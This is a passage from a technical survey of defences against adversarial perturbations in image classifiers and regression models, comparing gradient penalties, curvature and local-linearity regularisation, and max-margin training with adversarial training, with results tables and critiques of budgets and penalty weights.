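$$L(x)+\beta\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\lambda\,\big|\delta^*\!\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big|$$

Here δ* is the perturbation at which the straight-line estimate is most wrong, and β is a second penalty weight.

For the linear model with squared error, the γ term equals the part of the loss increase that the gradient penalty omits. With the earlier numbers, γ is ε²‖w‖₁² = 0.25 and the gradient term is 0.1, so with both penalty weights at 1 they add up to 0.35, the true rise in the loss. The γ term stays at 0.25 when the residual is zero, so it still favours smaller model weights among perfect fits.

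Finding δ* requires a search much like PGD, but for ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, Qin and colleagues needed only two steps, while the adversarial training they compared it with used 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The network also had higher robust accuracy (47.0% against 39.7%) and clean accuracy (72.7% against 69.2%). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method reached 51.1% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training.

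The short search works because local linearity regularisation penalises the curvature that makes short attacks fail. When Qin and colleagues ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with only one or two attack steps, the networks had a robust accuracy of 0%. Their γ was around 10, compared with around 0.1 after training with four or more steps, and the gradient at the clean images poorly predicted the loss at the attacked ones. Without its gradient term, local linearity regularisation reached 44.5% with two steps but only 1.6% with one, so a single step is not enough.

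The method depends on ε more directly than an ordinary gradient penalty does, because ε sets the region of the search. Qin and colleagues raised the radius gradually from zero to the full budget during training. But knowing the budget still did not tell them the weights, and they chose both by a sweep. Dividing their values by the weight they put on the clean loss gives:

| Dataset and budget | Weight β on the linearity term | Weight λ on the gradient term |
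|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 1 | 2 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 1 | 3 |

The bound suggests a weight of 1 for both terms. The gradient term already contains the budget through δ*, so a λ of 2 here corresponds to 2ε in the standard penalty, or less if δ* does not point in the direction of steepest rise. Even with a known budget and a separate curvature term, the best gradient weight in the sweep was higher than the bound suggests.

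Leaving out the gradient term lowered robust accuracy by 1.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet, although in theory the term is not strictly necessary. Qin and colleagues show that, for squared error and cross-entropy, a small γ roughly forces |δ·∇ₓL| to be small too, provided that a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate.

The method did not help at a budget of 16/255 on ImageNet. Its robust accuracy was 6.1%, about the same as an adversarially trained network's 6.3%, and its clean accuracy was much lower (51.2% against 64.1%). Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large, since some of the attacked images visibly contained parts of other objects.

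### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, have a method without ε in its formula. They start from a quadratic approximation of the loss. Let g be the input gradient, let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, and let ν be the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label then has a size of at least

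$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 1, this guaranteed distance approaches 1 as the curvature ν goes to zero. It is 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24. An exact gradient penalty would be the same in all these cases, because the gradient at the image is the same.

Their penalty measures how much the gradient changes over a short step:

$$\beta\,\big\|\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\big\|_2^2$$

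The vector z has length one and follows the signs of the gradient's entries, and h is the step length. The researchers chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average overlap between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43, where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

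They applied the penalty for 20 passes through the data to networks they had already trained normally. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of a smaller network from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. A gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD, leaving the larger network with 44.5% accuracy, so there was little sign of gradient masking. Under the stronger attack of Qin and colleagues, a published model trained this way kept 37.6% accuracy and their own version kept 45.4%. Penalising curvature alone thus recovers most of the benefit of adversarial training, which is strong evidence that curvature matters at the usual budgets.

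The defender still has to choose the distance h. It cannot shrink to zero, because a ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and the logits have no curvature within a piece. Only a step that reaches other pieces can measure the bends between them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used h = 1.5 on CIFAR-10, where they tested at a budget of 8 units. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they used a shorter step of 1.25 but tested at 12 units, so they did not set h in proportion to the budget.

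It is hard to say how h compares with the budget because the pixel scale is uncertain. On the stated scale of 0 to 255, a step of length 1.5 spread evenly over 3,072 values moves each one by only 0.027 units, about a three-hundredth of the budget. If the values instead ran from 0 to 1, the same step would move each by the equivalent of 6.9 units, suspiciously close to the budget of 8. The scale in the code is worth checking before reusing the number.

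The distance matters most for very confident classifiers. For the earlier linear classifier with tenfold weights, the loss gradient and the curvature are both almost zero at the image. Local linearity regularisation with too small a radius, or a curvature penalty with too short a step, would therefore miss the nearby boundary, as a short finite difference does. To detect what the gradient penalty misses here, a defender has to choose a distance that reaches the boundary, whether or not it equals the attacker's budget.

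## Robustness at the assumed budget and beyond it

Assuming too small a budget can reduce accuracy much more than assuming too large a one. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 and the input has two values, a and b. The value a equals y for 90% of inputs and −y for the rest, while b is always 0.1y. A classifier that uses only b makes no errors at a budget of 0.05, but an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can reverse the sign of b every time and reduce the accuracy to zero. A classifier that uses only a is right 90% of the time at either budget. A defender who prepares for 0.2 will therefore choose a, which is ten percentage points less accurate than b if the attacker uses 0.05. Preparing for 0.05 leads the defender to choose b instead, and the loss relative to a is ninety points if the attacker uses 0.2.

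Researchers can measure how much a mismatch between the assumed and actual budgets harms the performance of real networks by training several with different penalty weights and attacking them all at one budget, or by training one and attacking it at several budgets.

### Two assumed budgets, each tested at both

Finlay and Oberman trained two CIFAR-10 networks on 7-step attacks, one with a budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255, and tested both at both budgets. They also trained two networks with a finite-difference penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The table gives accuracy under the strongest of their four attacks on each image.

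| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial, assumed budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, assumed budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |

With adversarial training, overestimating the budget lowered accuracy at 2/255 by 6 points, and underestimating it lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 8 points. A defender who thought the two budgets equally likely would get an average robust accuracy of about 65% by training for 2/255 and 66% by training for 8/255. But training for 8/255 also lowers accuracy on clean images by 10 points, so it makes sense only if attacks are common or errors under attack are especially harmful.

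In the penalised networks, by contrast, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 improved accuracy at both budgets, by 6.5 points at 2/255 and 11.7 points at 8/255, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points. A weight of 0.1 was therefore too small for either budget. With only two weights, the experiment can't show where a larger λ would start to do harm.

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about 5% more robust than their best penalised models at both budgets. In the table, the network adversarially trained for the budget being tested leads by 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 points at 8/255. The lead at 8/255 is about 5 points only for the network adversarially trained for 2/255.

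The results for ℓ2 attacks also look less favourable once clean accuracy is taken into account. The network with a squared ℓ2 penalty and λ = 1 was the hardest to attack, but it misclassified 20.3% of clean images. With λ = 0.1, the average distance to a successful attack was 0.63 and the clean error was 8.0%. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks of 2/255 did better than the λ = 0.1 network on both measures, with a distance of 0.66 and a clean error of 6.2%, even though it was trained on attacks in a different norm from those used in the test.

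### Many penalty weights, one attack

The sweep by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues covers many more regularisation weights. All their networks had six convolutional layers, each followed by ReLUs, and one fully connected layer. The networks differed in training method and regularisation strength, and all were tested against PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, which is roughly a sixth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

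Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured vulnerability, the share of images whose predicted label the attack can change, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A classifier that gives every image the same label has zero vulnerability, but its accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10%. Low vulnerability therefore means little unless clean accuracy is also reported, and the most useful plot in the paper shows one against the other. Clean accuracy minus vulnerability is a lower limit on accuracy under the attack.

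As the regularisation strength grew, the gradients shrank and the vulnerability fell almost in proportion. The relation between gradient size and vulnerability was nearly the same for every training method. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was also nearly the same for ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient penalties, training on one-step attacks and training on 7-step PGD attacks. Only the cross-Lipschitz penalty gave a clearly worse trade-off, at high strengths.

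This is the best evidence that a gradient penalty can fully replace adversarial training, but it applies to a small budget. The straight-line estimate misses less of the damage at 1.3/255 than it would at 8/255, so the extra steps of PGD training help less.

The agreement between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties did not depend on using an ℓ∞ attack. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ℓ2 budget and DeepFool, the measured level of vulnerability changed, but it varied with the penalty weight in the same way. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's norm probably risks less than one who is unsure of the budget, at least when attacks change many pixels by small amounts.

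Assuming too large a budget leads to too much regularisation, which sacrifices too much accuracy for robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that accuracy falls rapidly once regularisation passes a certain point, when many adversarial perturbations are still invisible to people. Setting ε to the threshold of human perception, as they suggest in principle, could therefore greatly reduce accuracy in practice.

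In their experiments with PGD training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy hardly changed at first as the training budget grew, then began to fall at about 0.0005 in the paper's normalised units. This equals 0.01% of the pixel range, an eighth of the test attack's 0.08% budget. A defender in this setting who matched the training budget to the attacker's would therefore have lost some clean accuracy. The experiments did not include gradient penalties, so the exact threshold may not apply to them.

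### One network, several attacks

Yu and colleagues kept the penalty weight fixed and varied the attack. Their MNIST network, trained with a penalty on the gradient of the logit margin, classified 98.4% of clean images correctly. They attacked it at three ℓ∞ budgets and compared it with a network that had a penalty on the cross-entropy gradient:

| Network | Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
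| No defence | ten steps, cross-entropy loss | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cross-entropy gradient penalty | ten steps, cross-entropy loss | 87.9% | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| Margin gradient penalty | one step (FGSM) | 91.6% | 68.5% | 28.2% |
| Margin gradient penalty | ten steps, cross-entropy loss | 90.0% | 52.6% | 5.9% |
| Margin gradient penalty | ten steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | 92.2% | 69.4% | 32.4% |

The two penalties performed almost equally well at a budget of 0.1, and the difference between them appeared only at larger budgets.

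These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the attacks were weak by later standards. Each multi-step attack took ten steps of 0.05. At a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 32.4% under the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 5.9% under the one with the cross-entropy loss, so the Carlini–Wagner version was far from finding the worst perturbations. Counting an image as correct only if it withstood every attack, as AutoAttack does, might have reduced the 5.9% further.

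The attack settings printed for speech commands can't be right either. Eight steps of 0.002 can move an input value by at most 0.016, so the attack would give the same result at every budget above 0.016. Yet the accuracy of the network with the margin penalty fell from 48.6% at a budget of 0.25 to 8.9% at 0.75.

Yu and colleagues tested only one penalty weight, so even a stronger attack would not have shown why the MNIST network fails at 0.3. A larger weight might have kept more accuracy there, or curvature might have made the penalty ineffective at any weight.

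### The gradient penalty on ImageNet

Early results on ImageNet were discouraging. Finlay and Oberman used a squared ℓ2 penalty to train a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with ReLUs. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable.

| Training | Clean top-5 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy at 2/255 | Top-5 accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
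| Ordinary | 93.1% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.3% | 29.4% | 2.5% |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 89.7% | 47.2% | 4.1% |

Both attack budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, although the ℓ2 penalty corresponds to ℓ2 attacks. Increasing λ tenfold improved robustness by 18 points at 2/255 but by less than 2 points at 8/255, where the network had almost no robustness with either weight. Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because multi-step adversarial training would have taken too long.

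Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results in 2024 with the base-size Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. They used double backpropagation to penalise the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on clean images, with 1.5 times the weight that the derivation gives for a budget of 4/255. They tested the network with AutoAttack and compared its results with those of a leading adversarial training method, which used 3-step attacks of 4/255. All three networks in the comparison started from ordinary training.

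| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a budget of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. It came within 1.2 points of adversarial training at 2/255 and within half a point at 1/255, with slightly higher clean accuracy. These results are far better than the 47.2% that Finlay and Oberman's network reached at 2/255, especially since their figure uses the more lenient top-5 measure. The two papers differ in architecture, training recipe, and the norm and weight of the penalty, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the improvement.

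A training step took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 seconds with adversarial training and 0.75 seconds with ordinary training. A step with the penalty therefore took 63% as long as one with adversarial training and about two and a half times as long as an ordinary one. Double backpropagation needed the equivalent of five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training and two for ordinary training.

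The 1/255 and 2/255 columns give results for attackers that use less than the assumed budget. Both defended networks do well against them, but training for a stronger attacker lowered their clean accuracy by more than six points. A network trained for 1/255 would probably have lost less. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not train one, so the total loss from overestimating the budget is unknown.

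For budgets above 4/255, the evaluation used PGD with 100 steps, which takes less compute than AutoAttack, and raised the budget gradually from 0 to 32/255. The accuracy gap between the two networks grew with the budget at first but never reached ten percentage points. Both networks still classified at least about 10% of the images correctly at budgets below 12/255, which is three times the assumed budget. Chance accuracy is 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

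With both the penalty and adversarial training, robustness therefore declines gradually beyond the assumed budget instead of collapsing. However, this test makes the curve look better than it is. At 4/255, the penalised network kept 54% accuracy under PGD but 51.58% under AutoAttack, so the true accuracies at larger budgets are probably lower too. A gap of less than ten points is also a poor measure at the largest budgets, because the gap has to shrink as both accuracies approach zero.

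Gradient masking does not seem to explain the main result. PGD perturbations made for the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, so they were less effective than direct attacks. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack increased its success by only 0.02 points.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network at 8/255. The network reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training, but its clean accuracy was much higher (77.74% against 69.81%). This comparison is less convincing than the one on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list the adversarially trained network's training budget as 4, which may be left over from the ImageNet experiments or may mean that it was trained for half the test budget. Its 42% is also low for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues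 reported 48.8% at the same budget, although with a different network and attack.

### ReLU and smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of their success to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Swin Transformers use GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. GeLU multiplies its input by a function that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

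To isolate this effect, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLUs, or with SiLUs, a similar smooth function. This reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each network for three passes through the data, and gave the original ReLU network the same extra training. They then trained copies of each network for 50 passes with either the gradient penalty or 3-step adversarial training, and tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255.

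| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by one point with adversarial training and by 23 points with the gradient penalty. The penalised ReLU network also lost most of its clean accuracy, so its training had failed rather than simply traded accuracy for robustness.

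A network with a single unit shows what goes wrong. Let the unit have input x, weight w and output s(wx), where s is the activation function. The input gradient is w·s′(wx), and to reduce it, training needs its derivative with respect to the weight:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\Big(w\,s'(wx)\Big)=s'(wx)+w\,x\,s''(wx)$$

The last term measures how a change in the weight alters the slope of the unit. For a ReLU, s″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. The term therefore disappears, and the derivative does not show when a small change in the weight would switch the unit on or off and make the input gradient jump. GeLU and SiLU have a nonzero s″ around the origin, so the derivative includes the change in slope.

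Gradient penalties can still work with ReLUs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used ReLU networks, and their penalties matched adversarial training at 1.3/255. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks also had ReLUs, and the one with λ = 1 kept 91% clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman used finite differences, which can capture a unit switching within the step. In the experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, exact double backpropagation failed at one fairly heavy penalty weight. A smaller weight might have preserved the ReLU network's clean accuracy, though probably with little robustness at 4/255.

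Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could crash, even with smooth activations, unless they used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and started with a very low learning rate. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, so a step size that suits the later stages can be far too large at first. They suggest that this may explain some earlier failures of gradient regularisation.

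### A local penalty without input gradients

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested a related method on MNIST. Like gradient regularisation, it penalises the network's sensitivity near each clean image, but it does so without computing input gradients. Its results show the same dependence on distance.

Each linear piece of a ReLU network has its own pattern of active units, which Johnson and Rim use to find a few directions in which the network's output is likely to change. For layer ℓ, they take the difference between the values before and after the ReLUs and carry it through the remaining layers with the ReLUs left out. This gives a vector φ_ℓ of changes to the logits f(x). Their training loss is

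$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{\ell}L\big(f(x)+\gamma\,\phi_\ell,\;\hat y\big)$$

where ŷ is the network's own prediction for the clean image and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is large if adding one of these changes to the logits would alter the prediction. One pass through the training data took 12.7 seconds, about the same as adversarial training with three attack steps and a ninth of the time for 40 steps.

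They compared this network with one trained on 3-step PGD attacks and one trained on 40-step PGD attacks. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. Relative ℓ2 budgets are fractions of the image's ℓ2 norm, which is about 9.2 on MNIST.

| Test budget | No defence | New penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ℓ2, 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
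| Relative ℓ2, 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| Relative ℓ2, 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| Relative ℓ2, 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| ℓ∞, 0.05 | 90.32% | 95.46% | 97.34% | 97.44% |
| ℓ∞, 0.15 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches 3-step PGD training for relative ℓ2 budgets up to 0.02 and 40-step training up to 0.012. The claim is correct but shows little, because an undefended network does almost as well at these budgets. At 0.02, the network trained with the new penalty makes 34 fewer errors on 10,000 images than the undefended one. Johnson and Rim say that the differences at individual budgets need replication with more random seeds.

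The results at larger budgets are more informative. At a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.075, the new penalty achieves about 80% of 40-step training's improvement over no defence. At 0.15 in the ℓ∞ norm, it achieves only 26% of the improvement and trails 40-step training by 35 points.

That 35-point gap reflects both a larger perturbation and a change of norm. The PGD networks trained on relative ℓ2 attacks of 0.075, so no network in the table was trained on ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 also allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 4.2, three times the table's largest ℓ2 budget of about 1.4. When both training and testing use the ℓ2 norm, the largest gap is 15.7 points.

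Johnson and Rim write that all their defended models were trained at a perturbation radius of 0.075, but this can describe only the PGD networks. Their own loss contains no radius, and they warn against confusing γ with one. Even without an assumed budget in its formula, the new penalty worked best at short distances, where the same units stay active and the local description holds.

In their checks on the undefended network, AutoAttack succeeded on 28% of images at a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.1. Their own PGD attack succeeded on less than 10%, even with 20 runs of 1,000 steps each. A ten-step attack like the ones Yu and colleagues used in older work can therefore miss far more adversarial examples than its users expect.

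### What a better weight can recover

When a penalised network is less robust than an adversarially trained one, the defender may have chosen the wrong penalty weight λ, or the gradient at the clean image may not contain enough information. Varying λ alone can help distinguish these two causes.

Finlay and Oberman's networks with λ = 0.1 were penalised too weakly, since a larger weight recovered much of the lost accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall rapidly at high regularisation strengths because the penalty was too strong, and a smaller weight would avoid this.

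The gap on ImageNet at 4/255 is mostly of a different kind. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues varied the penalty's weight by multiplying the cross-entropy by 2 − λ and the penalty by λ. They used λ = 1.2 for their main network, but robust accuracy in the sweep was highest at λ = 1.4, where the relative weight of the penalty is 1.4/0.6, or 2.3 times the derived one. The standard derivation gives this weight for an attacker with a budget of 9.3/255. The excess is in the same direction as in Nguyen and Raff's malware experiment, but much smaller than the factor of 29 found there.

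This change raised robust accuracy from 51.58% to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. It reduced the gap to adversarial training by about a fifth, from 4.54 points to 3.64, and no weight in the sweep closed the rest. Some of the gain may come from longer training rather than the better weight, because the networks in the sweep were trained for 30 more passes than the main one.

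In principle, no value of λ can remove such a gap, because two networks with the same loss and gradient at every clean image have the same penalised loss. The ImageNet networks come close to this case. The penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average ℓ2 gradient norm on clean images, 0.31, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Their average curvature at the clean images was also nearly the same (0.79 and 0.75).

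Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the penalised and adversarially trained networks while moving from each clean image towards a perturbation that 5-step PGD had found within 4/255. The gradient norm and the curvature rose in both networks, but more steeply in the penalised one. Its loss was lower than the adversarially trained network's very close to the clean image and higher further out. In a separate test with random perturbations of up to 4/255, its average departure from linearity was more than twice that of the adversarially trained network. The penalty had reduced the gradient at the clean images, and a larger λ would mostly reduce it further there.

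The gap's growth with the budget also fits this explanation. The gap was 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, growing by factors of 2.8 and 3.8 with successive doublings of the budget. The error of a straight-line estimate grows roughly fourfold each time the distance doubles. This is only suggestive, because accuracy is not proportional to loss and the adversarial training targeted 4/255 specifically.

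If the clean image is the wrong place to measure the gradient, penalising the gradient at perturbed images should help. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 56.49% robust accuracy this way, slightly more than adversarial training. However, they started from the adversarially trained network and trained it for only one more pass through the data, so most of the robustness came from the earlier adversarial training. Starting instead from the network trained with the penalty on clean images, penalising gradients at images with random noise raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 52.04%.

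A first-order method can also fail when the assumed budget is correct. Training on one-step attacks is equivalent to a gradient penalty for small enough ε, but at 4/255 the two behaved differently on the Swin Transformer. After 57 passes, a network trained on one-step attacks with random starting points had 52% accuracy against FGSM and less than 10% against 100-step PGD. It had probably learned to lower its loss at the points that one-step attacks reach, while other perturbations nearby still produced a higher loss. Training with the gradient penalty does not involve fitting such distant points, and the network trained that way did not collapse.

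With finite differences, the effects of the weight and the approximation are harder to separate, because a larger λ also reduces the curvature, which can make the straight-line estimate more accurate. Finlay and Oberman used their robustness bound to calculate an upper limit on the error rate under attack. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this limit was 100% with λ = 0.1, which guarantees nothing, and 55.3% with λ = 1. These limits are only estimates, and the measured error at λ = 1 was 58.7%, above the calculated limit.

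## Defences that do not fix one budget in advance

The gradient penalty is computed from the loss at each clean input, and the defender chooses its strength. Other methods derive a distance from the training data or the network itself, or penalise the attacker for moving an input. Most of these methods still involve a perturbation budget ε in tuning or testing the network.

### A radius taken from the training data

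Nguyen and Raff designed a defence for regression, which they call adversarial numerical stability regularisation. It gives each training example its own radius and its own allowance for how much the prediction may change, and it takes both from the nearest other training example. Let xᵢ be an example with target yᵢ, let xᵢ′ be its nearest neighbour with target yᵢ′, and let Δ = f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ + δ) be the change in the prediction f when the input moves by δ. The penalty is

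$$\Omega_i=\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|<\beta\|x_i-x_i'\|}\Big[\Delta^2\cdot \mathbf{1}\big(|\Delta|>|y_i-y_i'|\big)\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and β scales the radius. Training adds λΩ to the squared error. The program estimates the average from 100 random perturbations for each example, so it does not need to differentiate with respect to the input.

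Suppose a house's nearest neighbour is 0.5 away in normalised features and its price differs by $2,000. With β = 1, the program samples perturbations of up to 0.5. A perturbation that moves the predicted price by $3,000 adds to the penalty, but one that moves it by $1,500 does not.

The table gives squared errors on test data. The last three columns are errors under PGD with a budget of 0.1.

| Target | Stability penalty, no attack | Stability penalty, PGD | Gradient penalty, PGD | No defence, PGD |
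|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.8 | 25.0 | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Murders | 252 | 287 | 1,910 | 2,010 |
| CT slice position | 145 | 321 | 376 | 522 |
| Malware risk | 0.062 | 0.251 | 0.157 | 0.322 |
| Compressor wear | 0.00031 | 0.0118 | 0.0142 | 0.0173 |
| Turbine wear | 0.00016 | 0.0127 | 0.0133 | 0.0132 |

The stability penalty was the best individual defence under PGD on every target except malware risk. Its most striking result, on murders, comes mostly from a better fit to the data. The undefended network had an error of 1,840 without an attack, and the fall from 1,840 to 252 accounts for 92% of the improvement under PGD. Training with the pseudo-Huber loss, which gives outliers less weight, also brought the error under PGD down to 354. The result for house prices is better evidence of robustness, because the error under attack halved while the error without an attack stayed the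 same. On CT slices, the penalty raised the error without an attack from 94 to 145, and on turbine wear the improvement was much smaller than the variation between runs.

Random perturbations are a weak substitute for an attack, and Nguyen and Raff concede that their samples may miss the region where the adversarial examples are. In a linear model with n equally large weights, a typical random perturbation needs a radius of 0.1 × √(3n) to change the prediction as much as an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1. That radius is 0.62 for the 13 features of the housing data and 3.8 for the 482 features of the malware data. So even a defender who knew ε would not know the right sampling radius.

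Nguyen and Raff searched for β between 0.5 and 8 and for λ between 0.1 and 10, and kept the values that gave the lowest error under PGD at a budget of 0.1. Their tuning therefore still depends on a chosen budget. They tested at no other budget, so it is unknown whether the penalty works better than a gradient penalty when the attacker's budget differs from the one used in tuning.

### Distances estimated from the network

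For a classifier, the natural distance is the one from an image to the decision boundary. If m(x) is the logit margin, the straight-line estimate of this distance is

$$\hat d(x)=\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_*}$$

Jakubovitz and Giryes used this kind of estimate to justify their Jacobian penalty. The estimate requires a choice of norm but no perturbation budget, and in a deep network the true distance may be smaller than estimated.

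Turning the estimate into a lower bound requires a limit on how steep the network can be. If the margin falls by at most L for each unit of distance, anywhere in the input space, then no perturbation smaller than m(x)/L can change the label. The smallest such L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. Finlay and Oberman build on earlier bounds of this kind, including those of Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), which use an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. A local bound needs a limit K on the gradient norm only within some distance R of the image, and then guarantees a distance of

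$$\min\!\Big(\frac{m(x)}{K},\;R\Big)$$

The guarantee stops at R because the network could be much steeper beyond it. With a margin of 2 and K = 10, the bound is 0.2 if the limit holds up to R = 0.5, but only 0.1 if it holds up to R = 0.1. Although R resembles a budget, the defender doesn't have to fix it in advance and can try many values for each image, keeping the largest bound.

Finlay and Oberman's bound, introduced earlier, uses the gradient at the image and a limit ω(ε) on how far the loss can rise above its linear estimate. This bound can also give ε as an output if the program searches for the largest ε that satisfies the inequality, which is the distance the image can withstand.

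Both bounds depend on maxima over all possible inputs, which nobody can compute exactly except for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated these maxima by recording the largest value in each of many batches, fitting an extreme value distribution to those values, and taking a value from its tail. The table compares the resulting average ℓ2 distances with the smallest perturbations their attacks found.

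| Network | Bound from L | Bound from ω | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.006 | 0 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.036 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.26 | 1.23 | 1.75 |

The bound from L is weak because it applies the steepest gradient found anywhere to every image. For ℓ∞ attacks it guaranteed nothing at any distance. The bound from ω is closer to the error rates the attacks caused, but it relies on an estimated maximum, and the guarantee fails if that estimate is too low. For the CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained at 2/255, the bound gave a maximum error rate of 16.0% at that budget, but the attacks caused 16.8%. Finlay and Oberman therefore call these figures heuristic measures of robustness.

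They take little computation, though. Once the maxima have been estimated, each image needs one evaluation of the network and one gradient, while randomised smoothing needs tens of thousands of evaluations. A defender can use them to find out what a finished network withstands, but not to choose which λ to train with.

### Training on the distance to the boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, put the distance to the boundary into the training objective. They argue that any single ε is wrong for some images, because images differ in how far they can move before their label becomes ambiguous. Their method, max-margin adversarial training, gives a correctly classified image at distance d from the boundary a loss of

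$$\max(0,\;d_{\max}-d)$$

With a cap d_max of 12/255, a correctly classified image 3/255 from the decision boundary has a loss of 9/255, and one 15/255 away has zero loss. Misclassified images get an ordinary classification loss.

Because d is the result of a search, it is not obvious how to differentiate it with respect to the weights. Ding and colleagues prove that differentiating through the search is unnecessary. At the nearest boundary point, the correct class and a wrong class have equal scores. A small training step that lowers the loss at that point favours the correct class there, which pushes the boundary further from the input. It is therefore enough to find this point and take an ordinary training step on it.

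To find a boundary point, the program runs PGD with the radius saved from the last time it used the image. It then searches along the line from the clean image through the attacked one for the point where the label changes. If this point is within d_max of the clean image, the program adds it to the training batch. Training on boundary points alone made the loss so flat that PGD became worse at finding them, so Ding and colleagues gave the loss on clean images a weight of one third.

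Adversarial training with a fixed ε has no such guarantee for images that are closer to the boundary than ε. Lowering the worst loss at distance ε can leave the boundary where it is or bring it closer. Ding and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks. They found that 37.8% of the training images they tracked were less than 0.05 from the boundary after adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training with a cap of 3.

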